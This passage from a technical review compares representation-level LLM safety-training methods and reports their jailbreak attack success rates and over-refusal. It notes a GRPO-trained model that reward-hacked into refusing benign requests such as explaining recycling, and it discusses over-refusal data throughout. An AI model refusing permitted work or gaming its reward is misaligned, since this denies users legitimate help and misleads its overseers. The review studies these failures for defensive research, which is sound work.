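Before training, the distances were 1.16 in the smaller model and 2.48 in the larger one. On-policy training separated the prompts far less than the other two kinds, and GRPO reduced the separation in the smaller model. Hybrid training separated the prompts slightly more than supervised training at 7 billion parameters and slightly less at 1.5 billion. In both models, the four kinds of training rank in the same order by average attack success rate as by distance.

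The theory helps explain why on-policy training separated prompts so little. Both f-GRPO and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so they teach the model to tell harmful prompts from benign ones only if the reward model scores refusals higher for one kind and compliance higher for the other. An answer also can't score both above and below average, so the two distributions in f-GRPO never overlap. Their divergence is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't measure how different the prompts are.

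If the reward model scores refusals highly whatever the prompt, the model can learn to refuse, which is an example of reward hacking. The GRPO version of the smaller model refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. It scored 2.5% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, while the other trained versions scored between 25% and 41%. These results are hard to reconcile with its 97% attack success rate on SALAD, unless it refused many benign prompts and still answered most harmful ones, or the scoring counted some useless replies as successful attacks.

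The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training, because the purely on-policy runs also lacked the compliance–refusal answers. A reward model that reliably favoured refusals for harmful prompts and compliance for benign ones might have produced much more separation.

Individual runs fit the pattern less well than the averages. Across the 22 trained versions of each model, including those trained with DPO, KTO and BCO, the correlation between distance and SALAD attack success, calculated from the published figures, is −0.73 for the smaller model and −0.75 for the larger one. This is a little weaker than in the first paper but still substantial. But two f-GRPO versions of the larger model had nearly the same distance, 6.31 and 6.44, and attack success rates of 17% and 70%. The distances also vary between papers. For the smaller model after BCO, the first paper reports 11.77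 and the second 9.36, so small differences between methods mean little.

Haldar and colleagues also report an average robustness score, but the distance is one of its four components. A model with more separation scores higher even if it is no harder to attack, so the attack success rates are a fairer comparison.

### Reinforcement learning with reasoning

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) used on-policy training that penalizes blanket refusal. Its method, TARS, trains Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason in writing about a request before answering. TARS first trains the model lightly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, then applies reinforcement learning with GRPO on 2,000 prompts.

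Some of these prompts are harmful, some are ordinary requests, and some are borderline prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Kim and colleagues tried five mixtures, with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly stopped rising, the reasoning became very short, and the model started refusing harmless requests too.

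The reward depends on the kind of prompt. For a harmful prompt, a moderation system rates the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. If m is the highest rating, the safety reward is

r_safety = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

For ordinary and borderline prompts, a general reward model scores how well the answer completes the task, so a needless refusal gets a low reward. The total reward is zero if the reply doesn't follow the required format, which places the reasoning between two markers. This split reward creates the same contrast as compliance–refusal data, because refusing raises the reward only for harmful prompts and lowers it for the others.

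Kim and colleagues compared TARS with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning examples, with DPO, and with reinforcement learning without reasoning, all on the same prompts. They measured safety on HarmBench under four jailbreak methods and compliance on the safe half of XSTest, whose borderline prompts come from a different source than those in training. TARS had the best trade-off between safety and compliance. When the TARS model finished its reasoning in the proper format, it resisted 94.5% of attacks by the PAIR method, compared with 73.0% for SFT. For the GCG method, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%.

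Both reinforcement learning and reasoning contributed, since reinforcement learning without reasoning had a better overall trade-off than SFT with reasoning. TARS also had a better trade-off than two larger models trained with circuit breakers, a method that acts directly on hidden states, although the larger Llama model was only slightly behind on XSTest.

To find out why TARS worked, Kim and colleagues looked at the last layer's hidden states for GCG prompts and the safe XSTest prompts, before any reasoning. They projected these states into two dimensions with UMAP and fitted a soft-margin SVM. TARS had the largest margin of the four methods. They argue that because training updates all of the model's weights, learning to reason usefully also changes how the model represents the prompt before the reasoning starts.

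The margin is weak support for that explanation. UMAP distorts large distances, so margins are hard to compare between different models' plots. Kim and colleagues also optimised the GCG prompts separately against each model, so the harmful prompts differed between plots. GCG prompts also differ in style from XSTest questions, which may account for part of the separation. Even a reliable margin in the last layer would be little evidence about the intermediate layers.

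### Evidence from other layers

An earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), covered more of the network. It grouped activations with K-means, an algorithm that clusters points by distance without using labels. In the later layers, the clusters matched the safe and unsafe prompts, most clearly after stronger training methods such as DPO. Among the safety-trained models, those with more widely separated clusters were also safer.

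How much alignment appears to widen the separation depends on the measure. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared aligned models with the three base models they came from. Probes had an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models and 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models, while a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.834 to 0.846. Measured by AUROC, alignment adds only a few hundredths to the separation already present in the base models.

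The increase looks much larger in Bhattacharyya distance than in AUROC because the distance has no maximum. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the distance of 1.16 in the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98. Supervised training raised the distance thirteenfold, to an average of 15.2, but AUROC could only rise from 0.98 to 1. Most of the widening therefore adds distance between prompts that a probe could already tell apart.

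Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety can also reduce the separation. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a version fine-tuned on medical data, using 200 AdvBench and 200 Alpaca prompts. At layer 13 of 32, the fine-tuned version separated the two groups less well along all three directions tested. *Q-realign* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced the separation layer by layer while harmful answers became much more common.

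*DataShield* (2026) seems to disagree. In its plots, harmful and benign prompts remained clearly separable after fine-tuning on harmless data, and it attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply. But the groups can move closer together and still look separate. If Cohen's d fell from 4 to 3, for example, AUROC would fall only from 0.998 to 0.983, which would be hard to see in a plot.

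## Training methods that act on the hidden states directly

Ordinary safety training widens the separation between harmful and benign prompts as a by-product of changing the answers. Some newer methods put the hidden states into the loss itself. Most of them share one form:

L = c_h L_harm + c_b L_benign

L_harm shrinks as the hidden states of harmful text move away from their original positions, and L_benign grows if the hidden states of benign text move. The weights c_h and c_b balance the two terms. To compute them, training runs each text through both a frozen copy of the original model and the model being trained. Below, h is a token's hidden state in the frozen copy, and h′ is its hidden state in the model being trained. Most of these methods keep the original weights fixed and train LoRA adapters, small matrices whose output the model adds to that of its original weights.

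The harmful text used in training can be a prompt, an answer or both, but only a loss on prompt tokens directly moves the hidden states of harmful prompts away from those of benign ones. Since tokens attend only to earlier tokens, a prompt has the same hidden states whatever answer follows it. A loss on answer tokens can change those states only indirectly, through the weights that prompts and answers share.

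### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It turns each harmful hidden state away from its old direction and penalises any movement of the benign ones:

L_harm = max(0, cos(h′, h))

L_benign = ‖h′ − h‖

If h is (3, 4), the harm term starts at 1 and reaches 0 once h′ is at a right angle to h, for example at (−4, 3). Turning h′ further does not lower the term.

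Neither term in the loss compares harmful text with benign text, but the loss can still separate them because their hidden states share a large component. Suppose a harmful state and a benign state have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If training rotates the harmful state by 90 degrees and leaves the benign state unchanged, their cosine similarity can be at most √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31.

Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained adapters in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. The weight on the harm term started at its full value and fell to half, while the weight on the benign term rose from zero to the same level. Training therefore disrupted the harmful states first and gave more weight to preserving the benign ones later.

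The harmful examples were requests and answers from a model without safety training. The benign examples came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, and XSTest. The harm term covered both the user's text and the assistant's. But Llama 3 refuses most plain harmful requests, so running it on them doesn't necessarily produce the hidden states behind harmful answers. For this model, Zou and colleagues used harmful answers without the requests and added refusals of harmful requests to the benign set. If the benign term covers the prompt tokens of those refusals, it keeps the hidden states of harmful prompts close to their original values. In Llama 3, the method therefore probably acts mostly on the hidden states of answers.

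In Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate across ten settings, nine of which were attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. The score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation and instruction-following, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53.

A probe that leaves the model unchanged reduced attack success almost as much as circuit breakers did. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data to check every token of the answer and stop the model when one looked harmful. They set the threshold so that false alarms on ordinary requests roughly matched the refusal rate of the model with circuit breakers. Across five settings, average attack success on Llama 3 was 32.6% without either defence, 9.0% with a linear probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The linear probe therefore achieved 80% of the circuit breakers' reduction on Llama 3, and it achieved 89% on Mistral. The comparison favours the probes,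 since the attacks were not optimised against them. Still, the hidden states of the original model evidently contained much of the information that circuit breakers act on.

### RepBend

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* replaces the cosine in the harm term with a distance. Its method, RepBend, minimises

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos(A_u) + γ KL

where v_s and v_u are the changes h′ − h for safe and unsafe text. The cosine term is the average similarity among the new unsafe states. It draws them together, so that the model gives similar refusals and not random text. The KL term keeps the model's output probabilities on safe prompts close to the original ones.

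The safe text includes harmful prompts with safe answers, and the unsafe text includes harmful prompts with harmful answers. The two distance terms would conflict on the prompts, but not on the answers, because a prompt's hidden states are the same whichever answer follows it.

Harmful and harmless prompts nevertheless moved apart. On 1,000 prompts of each kind from WildJailbreak, one of the training sources, the Euclidean distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two kinds increased, especially in later layers. RepBend applies its loss from layer 20 onwards, so the evidence for earlier layers is weaker.

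The harm term has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as the unsafe states move further, and training has to stop before the model breaks down. The results were sometimes sensitive to the weights of the four terms.

### A triplet loss

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, added a term that explicitly pushes harmful and benign states apart. They started from the triplet loss, which researchers first developed for face recognition. It requires an example to be closer to a similar example than to a dissimilar one by at least a margin m. Let μ′ be the average of the new harmful states in a training batch, and d a distance. The two losses are

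L_harm = max(0, d(h′, μ′) − d(h′, h) + m_h)

L_benign = max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, μ′) + m_b)

The loss pulls each harmful state toward the other harmful ones and away from its old position, while keeping each benign state near its old position and far from the harmful ones. Once a state meets its margin, this loss is zero and stops moving it. As in RepBend, a KL term protects the outputs on benign text.

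To illustrate one update, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, d is the Euclidean distance, and both margins are 5. Partway through training, μ′ is (5, 3).

- A harmful prompt was at (2, 1) in the original model and is now at (2, 3). It is 3 from the harmful average and 2 from its old position, so its loss is 3 − 2 + 5 = 6. Moving right would bring it closer to the average, and moving up would take it further from its old position. The gradient is (−1, −1), so a step of size 0.5 against it leads to (2.5, 3.5). Both distances are then 2.55 and the loss is 5.
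- A benign prompt was at (1, 1) and is now at (1, 0). It is 1 from its old position and 5 from the harmful average, so its loss is 1 − 5 + 5 = 1. The gradient is (0.8, −0.4), and the same step size leads to (0.6, 0.2). The prompt is now 0.89 from its old position and 5.22 from the harmful average, and its loss is 0.68.

The distance between the two prompts has grown from 3.16 to 3.81. The example moves the states directly and keeps μ′ fixed, but real training changes the weights, which moves every state at once.

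Circuit breakers are a special case of this loss. With d(h′, h) = 1 − cos(h′, h), a margin of 1 and no attraction to μ′, the harm loss becomes max(0, 1 − (1 − cos(h′, h))) = max(0, cos(h′, h)). RepBend corresponds to an infinite margin.

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompt-answer pairs, and took the harmful states from layers 20 to 31. In some runs, they added hard examples. A small module inside the network altered the hidden states so that the model would answer harmful requests, and they then computed the loss on those altered states.

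Their hardest test was an attack on the embeddings. They ran it in six configurations on each of 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful result for each request. By the stricter of two automatic judges, the attack succeeded on 37 requests with the original Llama 3, 16 with RepBend, 12 with circuit breakers and 5 with the triplet loss, which fell to 2 when hard examples were used. On Mistral, the triplet loss had a small advantage over circuit breakers, with the attack succeeding on 14 requests compared with 17.

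It is less clear that separating harmful from benign states caused the improvement. When Simko and colleagues removed the term that pushes benign states away from the harmful average, the embedding attack succeeded on 3 requests, compared with 5 for the full loss. GCG's success rate was 1.4% without the term and 0% with it. These differences are too small to show an effect in either direction. The version without the term did much better than RepBend, and the main difference between the two is that this version has finite margins, so the margins may matter more than the extra separation.

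### Losses on the prompts themselves

*Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* (Zhao, Wang and Shen, 2026) introduces ES2, a method that enlarges the distance between the hidden states of harmful and safe prompts. It is meant to counter attacks that shift a harmful prompt's hidden states towards the safe region. A wider gap should make these attacks harder if the attacker can shift the states only a limited distance.

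To protect general ability, ES2 compares the model's outputs on harmless prompts with those of the original model:

KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / p′(w))

The sum runs over the tokens w in the vocabulary, where p is the original model's probability for a token and p′ is the new model's. If the original model starts a reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the new model does so 60% and 40% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.23. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are unchanged. Circuit breakers hold the benign hidden states in place, but the KL term constrains only the outputs, so the hidden states of benign prompts can move too, as long as the replies stay the same.

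Zhao and colleagues report that several open models scored substantially better on standard safety benchmarks, with general ability comparable to that of the original models. This fits the idea that separating prompts helps, but a gain in safety alone can't show whether the models' intermediate layers separate unfamiliar prompts better.

*HARC* (2026) uses a loss that trains the hidden states of harmful prompts to point along both a harm direction and a refusal direction, so that an attack would have to suppress both. It applies the same kind of loss to the average hidden state of the first 32 answer tokens. HARC also trains on written refusals, and it gives its KL term the largest weight because fine-tuning damages general ability most easily.

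### Separation that fades during the answer

A model that separates harmful from benign prompts well may stop doing so once it has started on a harmful answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, trained linear probes at each layer and token position of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each harmful conversation had a benign counterpart under the same jailbreak. Probe accuracy fell as the harmful answers grew longer, even after their wording had made the harm clear.

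The aligned model's predictions showed a similar pattern. It gave the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability, but it gave the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as the base model did. Safety training seems to have mainly changed how the answer begins. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training data contain too few examples in which a harmful opening leads to a safe continuation.

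Their method, DeepAlign, creates such examples. A language model rewrites each harmful question as a harmless one with nearly the same wording, and the model to be trained answers the rewritten question. Training then shows the model the harmful question, the opening of a harmful answer and the rest of the safe answer. Let s be the original model's hidden states in the harmless conversation and b those in the harmful one. The loss moves the new states in the direction s − b:

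L_harm = −α cos(h′_context, s − b) − β cos(h′_completion, s − b)

L_benign = −cos(h′, h)

The context is the last few tokens of the harmful opening, and the completion is the safe text after it. DeepAlign leaves out earlier harmful tokens so that the model can still recognise what it has written. The losses use the last layer's hidden states, and training changes layers 21 to 30. Since both loss terms act mainly on answer tokens, DeepAlign doesn't directly separate prompts.

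Each part was necessary. Removing the context term raised the success rate of FLRT, an automated jailbreak method, from 2% to 96%. Removing the completion term raised it to 92%, and replacing the safe answers with refusals raised it to 76%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained only to refuse depends on a single direction, which attacks can suppress.

### Attack success, ability and over-refusal

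For Llama 3 8B, the main results of the four methods with published figures are as follows.

| Method | Text in the loss | Attack success | General ability | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Prompts and answers | 38.1% → 3.8% | MT-Bench 8.05 → 8.00 | OR-Bench refusals 11.9% → 53.7% |
| RepBend | Prompts with answers | 34.0% → 3.1% | Average of eight tests 67.1 → 65.9 | XSTest compliance 85.1% → 84.1% |
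| Triplet loss | Prompts with answers | 90.2% → 12.2% | GSM8K 75.4% → 74.3% | – |
| DeepAlign | Mainly answers | 65.3% → 2.4% | AlpacaEval 30.1% → 29.6% | OR-Bench refusals 11.9% → 10.1% |

The attack success rates can't be used to rank the methods because they are averages over different sets of attacks, except for the triplet loss figure, which covers only the embedding attack. On the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, the average success rate against circuit breakers was 31%, eight times the rate in the original paper. Nearly all of this came from three attacks, including FLRT.

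The ability scores also depend on who measured them. Simko and colleagues tested the published RepBend version of Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy had fallen from 75% to 49%. GSM8K is one of the eight tests in RepBend's own average, and a drop of that size would by itself have lowered that average by 3.3 points. The reported average fell by only 1.2 points, so either other scores rose or the two evaluations differed in some important way. The published RepBend version of Mistral showed no such loss.

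Variants of circuit breakers show the trade-off between safety and ability more directly. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of Llama 3's benign set, average attack success fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.0 to 7.7. In Mistral, pushing harmful states towards a random vector lowered attack success from 7.0% to 2.8% and the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1.

### Incoherent output

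A loss that pushes harmful states away from their original positions without giving them a new target can make the model produce nonsense. When *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* forced its model to begin a harmful email, the model continued with random tokens. *X-Boundary* (2025), a related method, turns dangerous passages in a model's written reasoning into gibberish.

Nonsense is safer than a harmful answer, but it makes attack success harder to measure. In the embedding attack on the triplet model, one judge counted 66% of attempts as successful and the other counted 12%. Simko and colleagues explain that the first judge often decides from an answer's opening words, even if the rest is incoherent.

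When Zhang and colleagues removed the benign term from DeepAlign, the model produced only nonsense. All three attacks they tried then failed completely, giving it a perfect safety score, but it also won none of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary requests. Even with the benign term, about 0.5% of DeepAlign's answers contained nonsense.

Incoherent output can also hide over-refusal. A benign prompt that sets off a circuit breaker may produce gibberish instead of an apology, so a search for words like "sorry" would miss the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked how improbable the text was, and Zhang and colleagues counted unrelated answers as refusals.

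### Distance from scale alone

A Euclidean loss can fall without any useful change in the model, because lengthening the hidden states increases the distances between them without reducing the overlap between harmful and benign prompts. Llama and Mistral models normalise the last hidden state before computing token scores, which removes its length, so a last-layer state ten times as long would give the same reply. Lengthening the state in an intermediate layer isn't quite as harmless, because later layers add their outputs to the longer state and so have less influence on it.

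Zou and colleagues found that hidden states often had much larger norms after circuit breaking, although the cosine loss neither rewards nor limits the norm. When this happens, a plot of Euclidean distances would exaggerate how much the separation had improved.

The triplet loss limits the growth but doesn't rule it out. Simko and colleagues used a balanced mix of Euclidean and cosine distance with margins of 500 and 1,500. The cosine distance can't exceed 2, so nearly all of each margin has to come from the Euclidean part. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the RepBend study is better evidence, because scaling all the states equally doesn't change it.

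### Easy benign prompts and shortcuts

The choice of benign examples matters as much as the loss. In Simko and colleagues' data, every benign example came from UltraChat, while the harmful ones came from two safety collections full of jailbreaks. The model can therefore lower the loss by amplifying differences in either harmfulness or style. Their tests of general ability include no borderline prompts, which would help show which difference the model amplified.

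If a training set contains only harmful prompts with alarming wording and benign prompts with plain wording, either harmfulness or wording separates the two groups perfectly. Adding borderline prompts, which are benign but have alarming wording, rules out wording as the sole criterion.

However, the model could still add the two features and treat anything above 1.5 as harmful. This rule classifies all the training prompts correctly but misses a harmful request in plain wording, (1, 0), which scores only 1. Matched pairs in plain wording, such as "How do I log in to my neighbour's email?" and "How do I log in to my own email?", rule this out because they add (1, 0) to the harmful side and keep (0, 0) on the benign side. If a model has learned such a shortcut, its separation of harmful from benign prompts may not carry over to new ones.

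The benefit of training on borderline prompts can be narrow, as circuit breakers show. Their benign training data included XSTest, and the published Llama 3 version still complied with 86% of XSTest prompts when *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* tested it. On benign WildJailbreak prompts, which look like jailbreaks, compliance fell to 52%, from 92% in the original model. OR-Bench refusals rose more than fourfold, as the table shows. Yet on 500 ordinary requests, Zou and colleagues found that refusals rose only from 2.2% to 6.2%. Kim and colleagues also used XSTest to compare TARS with circuit breakers, so their comparison probably overstated how well circuit breakers preserve compliance with benign prompts.

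When the RepBend researchers trained circuit breakers themselves, with WildJailbreak among the data, the resulting model complied with 89% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. So borderline prompts help, but the model seems to learn mainly about the kinds it was trained on. DeepAlign's low refusal rate on OR-Bench is more encouraging, because its matched pairs came from a different source. Zhang and colleagues credit the safe direction for this result, but their experiments don't separate its effect from the effect of the matched data.

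Other methods focus on the benign prompts that are hardest to tell from harmful ones. *X-Boundary* pushes harmful states away from those of borderline prompts. The trained model answers questions such as whether there are good programmes to warn children about abuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models are most likely to refuse benign prompts near the harmful cluster, and selects such prompts for preference training.

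*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) separates harmful prompts from benign ones that the model wrongly refuses, using the last token's hidden state at the final layer. A harmful and a benign prompt with cosine similarity s get the weight

max(0, s − O)

where O is a constant. If O were 0.2, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 would get a weight of 0.7, and a pair at 0.2 or below would get none. Training therefore can't lower the loss by moving easy pairs even further apart. The paper chose the final layer because it directly determines the next token, which makes the method less informative about intermediate layers.

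Borderline examples also need good answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, lets the model answer each one four times and trains on an answer that isn't a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. It refused 9% of the prompts all four times, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if every prompt had the same chance of refusal. The procedure discards those prompts, although the model most needs correction on them.

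*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two benign training sets, Alpaca and a set of prompts that share the features of harmful prompts that trigger refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses matched pairs for both training and testing, and reports separate refusal rates for 1,539 harmful prompts and their benign counterparts. A model that had learned only to recognise the topic would refuse both about equally often.

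## Why separation in intermediate layers might carry over to new kinds of harmful prompt

A separation loss depends only on the prompts in the training set, which might be questions about fraud and weapons. The argument that it could also help with a question about stalking has four premises:

- Different kinds of harmful prompt share a feature in the model's hidden states.
- Training strengthens that feature, and not some other difference between the training prompts.
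- Intermediate layers hold the feature in a general form, before later layers specialise in producing the response.
- The rest of the network uses the feature, so strengthening it makes the model refuse more harmful prompts.

A probe on an intermediate layer can work even if later layers don't use the feature, but all four premises must hold for the model to refuse by itself.

### Whether harmful prompts share a feature

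One test is to fit a harm direction on one source of prompts and apply it to others. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, did this in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, fitting on 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca. The test set also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the borderline prompts from XSTest, none of which was used for fitting. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

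This is good evidence that short, direct requests in English share a feature, but weaker evidence about harmful prompts in general. Some of the harmful test prompts also came from AdvBench, and every prompt was a single, cleanly formatted message.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used more varied prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). They left out one source of prompts at a time, found a direction using the others, and tested it on the source left out. AUROC was 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.74 in Gemma-4-12B. Adding a short instruction to classify the input raised Gemma's score to 0.93 without any change to its weights. Gemma apparently represents malicious prompts from different sources along different directions unless the prompt includes an instruction to classify. Asking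 for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved detection about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

Shah and colleagues' 55 probes are nearly parallel, which also seems to support a shared feature, but all of them used Alpaca as the benign set. On HarmBench, the combined probes did much worse in Qwen2-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, classifying too many harmful prompts as safe. Harmful prompts therefore seem to have more in common in some models than in others.

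### Which feature the training strengthens

Even if harmful prompts share a feature, training may strengthen a different one. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, one for harm and one for phrasing. All harmful training prompts lie at (1, 1) and all benign ones at (0, 0), because the harmful ones also happen to have a distinctive phrasing. The boundary with the largest margin runs halfway between the two points, 0.71 from each.

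Training could widen this margin by stretching the harm coordinate threefold or by stretching the phrasing coordinate threefold. Two new prompts show the difference, a harmful one with benign phrasing and a benign one with harmful phrasing:

| | Before training | Harm stretched | Phrasing stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Rule for "harmful" | harm + phrasing > 1 | 3 × harm + phrasing > 5 | harm + 3 × phrasing > 5 |
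| Margin | 0.71 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Harmful prompt, benign phrasing | (1, 0), on the boundary | (3, 0), right | (1, 0), wrong |
| Benign prompt, harmful phrasing | (0, 1), on the boundary | (0, 1), right | (0, 3), wrong |

The margin rises by the same amount in both models, but one classifies both new prompts correctly and the other gets both wrong. If both coordinates are equally noisy, other measures of separation on the training prompts don't distinguish the models either. Swapping the two coordinates turns one model into the other, so AUROC, the Fisher ratio and the Bhattacharyya distance are the same for both.

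Adding the benign prompt with harmful phrasing to the training set breaks the tie. The margin is then 0.5 before training. Stretching harm raises it to 1.5, while stretching phrasing leaves it at 0.5. But such a prompt rules out only the surface feature it varies, and real datasets differ in many ways. For example, Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't. Punctuation alone would have separated the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed it.

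A few counterexamples may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut either. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate always matched the label. Another was ten times as large but matched it only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% on new data in which the larger coordinate matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the larger coordinate and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, although the reliable coordinate alone would have given perfect accuracy.

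Puli and colleagues prove that maximising the margin can cause this failure, because a large feature needs only a small weight to produce a wide margin. To prevent it, they propose a loss that rises again once an example's margin passes a threshold, which discourages the classifier from giving some examples much wider margins than others. RepBend's harm term, by contrast, rewards extra distance without limit.

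Deep networks may be especially prone to shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a network can prefer a less predictive feature if that feature is more "available", meaning that the network is likely to use it for reasons other than its predictive value. This bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grew with depth.

Probes trained on real prompt collections pick up features specific to particular datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most influential features lost much of their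 weight or changed sign when one dataset was left out. However, these features turned out not to cause the drop in performance, so the datasets must also differ in ways that this analysis misses.

Fomin studied probes on models whose weights were fixed. Training a model with a separation loss on similar data could amplify the same dataset features, and this would be hard to detect from the training prompts alone.

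### What a wider margin guarantees

Wide margins are usually preferred because they tolerate larger shifts. If a hidden state lies 1.58 from the boundary, no shift shorter than that can move it across. A standard SVM widens the margin by keeping its weights small. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that, when no boundary separates the classes perfectly, training such an SVM is equivalent to minimising the worst possible training loss when an adversary may move the training points by a limited total distance. The SVM therefore has some protection against errors on new prompts if they are slightly disturbed copies of old ones.

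But a new kind of harmful prompt isn't necessarily a slight variation on an old one, and training can enlarge the shift between them along with the margin. In the example, changing a harmful prompt's phrasing initially moves it by 1. If training stretches the harm coordinate, the shift is still 1, which is less than the margin of 1.58, so the prompt stays on the harmful side. If training stretches the phrasing coordinate, the shift grows to 3 and the prompt crosses the boundary despite the wider margin. Whether separation carries over therefore depends on how the margin compares with the shifts that new prompts produce in the trained model, which can't be determined from the training prompts.

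### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a more general limit on the error on new data. For any classifier h from a chosen set, such as all linear probes at one layer,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_old and ε_new are the error rates on old and new prompts. The distance d measures how differently the classifiers in the set can behave on the two. To compute it, one takes a pair of classifiers and compares how often they disagree on old prompts and on new ones. The largest such difference over all pairs is ½d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the set achieves. (The version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

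To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h is wrong about a new prompt, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree on new prompts at most ½d more often than on old ones, and on an old prompt they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. So the new error of h is at most its old error, plus ½d, plus the old and new errors of h*, which add up to λ.

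The bound is often too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a closely related distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old data from new. If a linear classifier misclassifies only 5% of prompts from each group, ½d is at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The bound then allows an error of 90%, while guessing gives 50%. Prompt collections can be about this easy to tell apart, since Fomin's dataset classifiers identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time from the hidden states and 96.6% from the sparse features.

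The bound also can't show the improvement that separation training is supposed to bring. In the two-feature example, suppose the old prompts are the training prompts and the new ones are the two with mismatched phrasing. A classifier that uses only harm is always right, so λ is 0. A classifier that uses only phrasing agrees with the harm classifier on every old prompt and on no new one, so ½d is 1. Stretching a coordinate changes neither value, because linear classifiers can still split the points in the same ways. The bound is therefore 1 for both models, even though one gets both new prompts right and the other gets both wrong.

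Bringing old and new prompts closer together does not solve the problem either. If training erased the harm coordinate, half of the old prompts and half of the new ones would have a phrasing value of 1 and the rest 0, so d would be 0. A classifier could still be perfect on the old prompts, but it would be wrong about every new one, because λ would have risen from 0 to 1. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample of this kind, in which the error on new data grows as the error on old data shrinks. Measuring λ takes labelled examples of the new prompts, so *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the error that a learned representation adds in this way as unobservable.

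Both theories deal with worst cases, so transfer may still work even though they don't guarantee it. Only tests on new prompts can establish whether it does.

### Evidence on layers from outside safety research

The argument for intermediate layers is that the last layers fit the training task too closely. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this on image classifiers. Uselis and Oh kept each network fixed, trained a linear classifier on each layer using only ordinary training images, and tested it on images that differed from the training images. The table compares the best intermediate layer with the penultimate layer, whose output feeds the network's own final classifier.

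| Change in the test images | Dataset | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rare groups, such as blond men, count more | CelebA | 26.0 |
| | MultiCelebA | 25.2 |
| | Waterbirds | 7.7 |
| Colour no longer predicts the digit | CMNIST | 7 |
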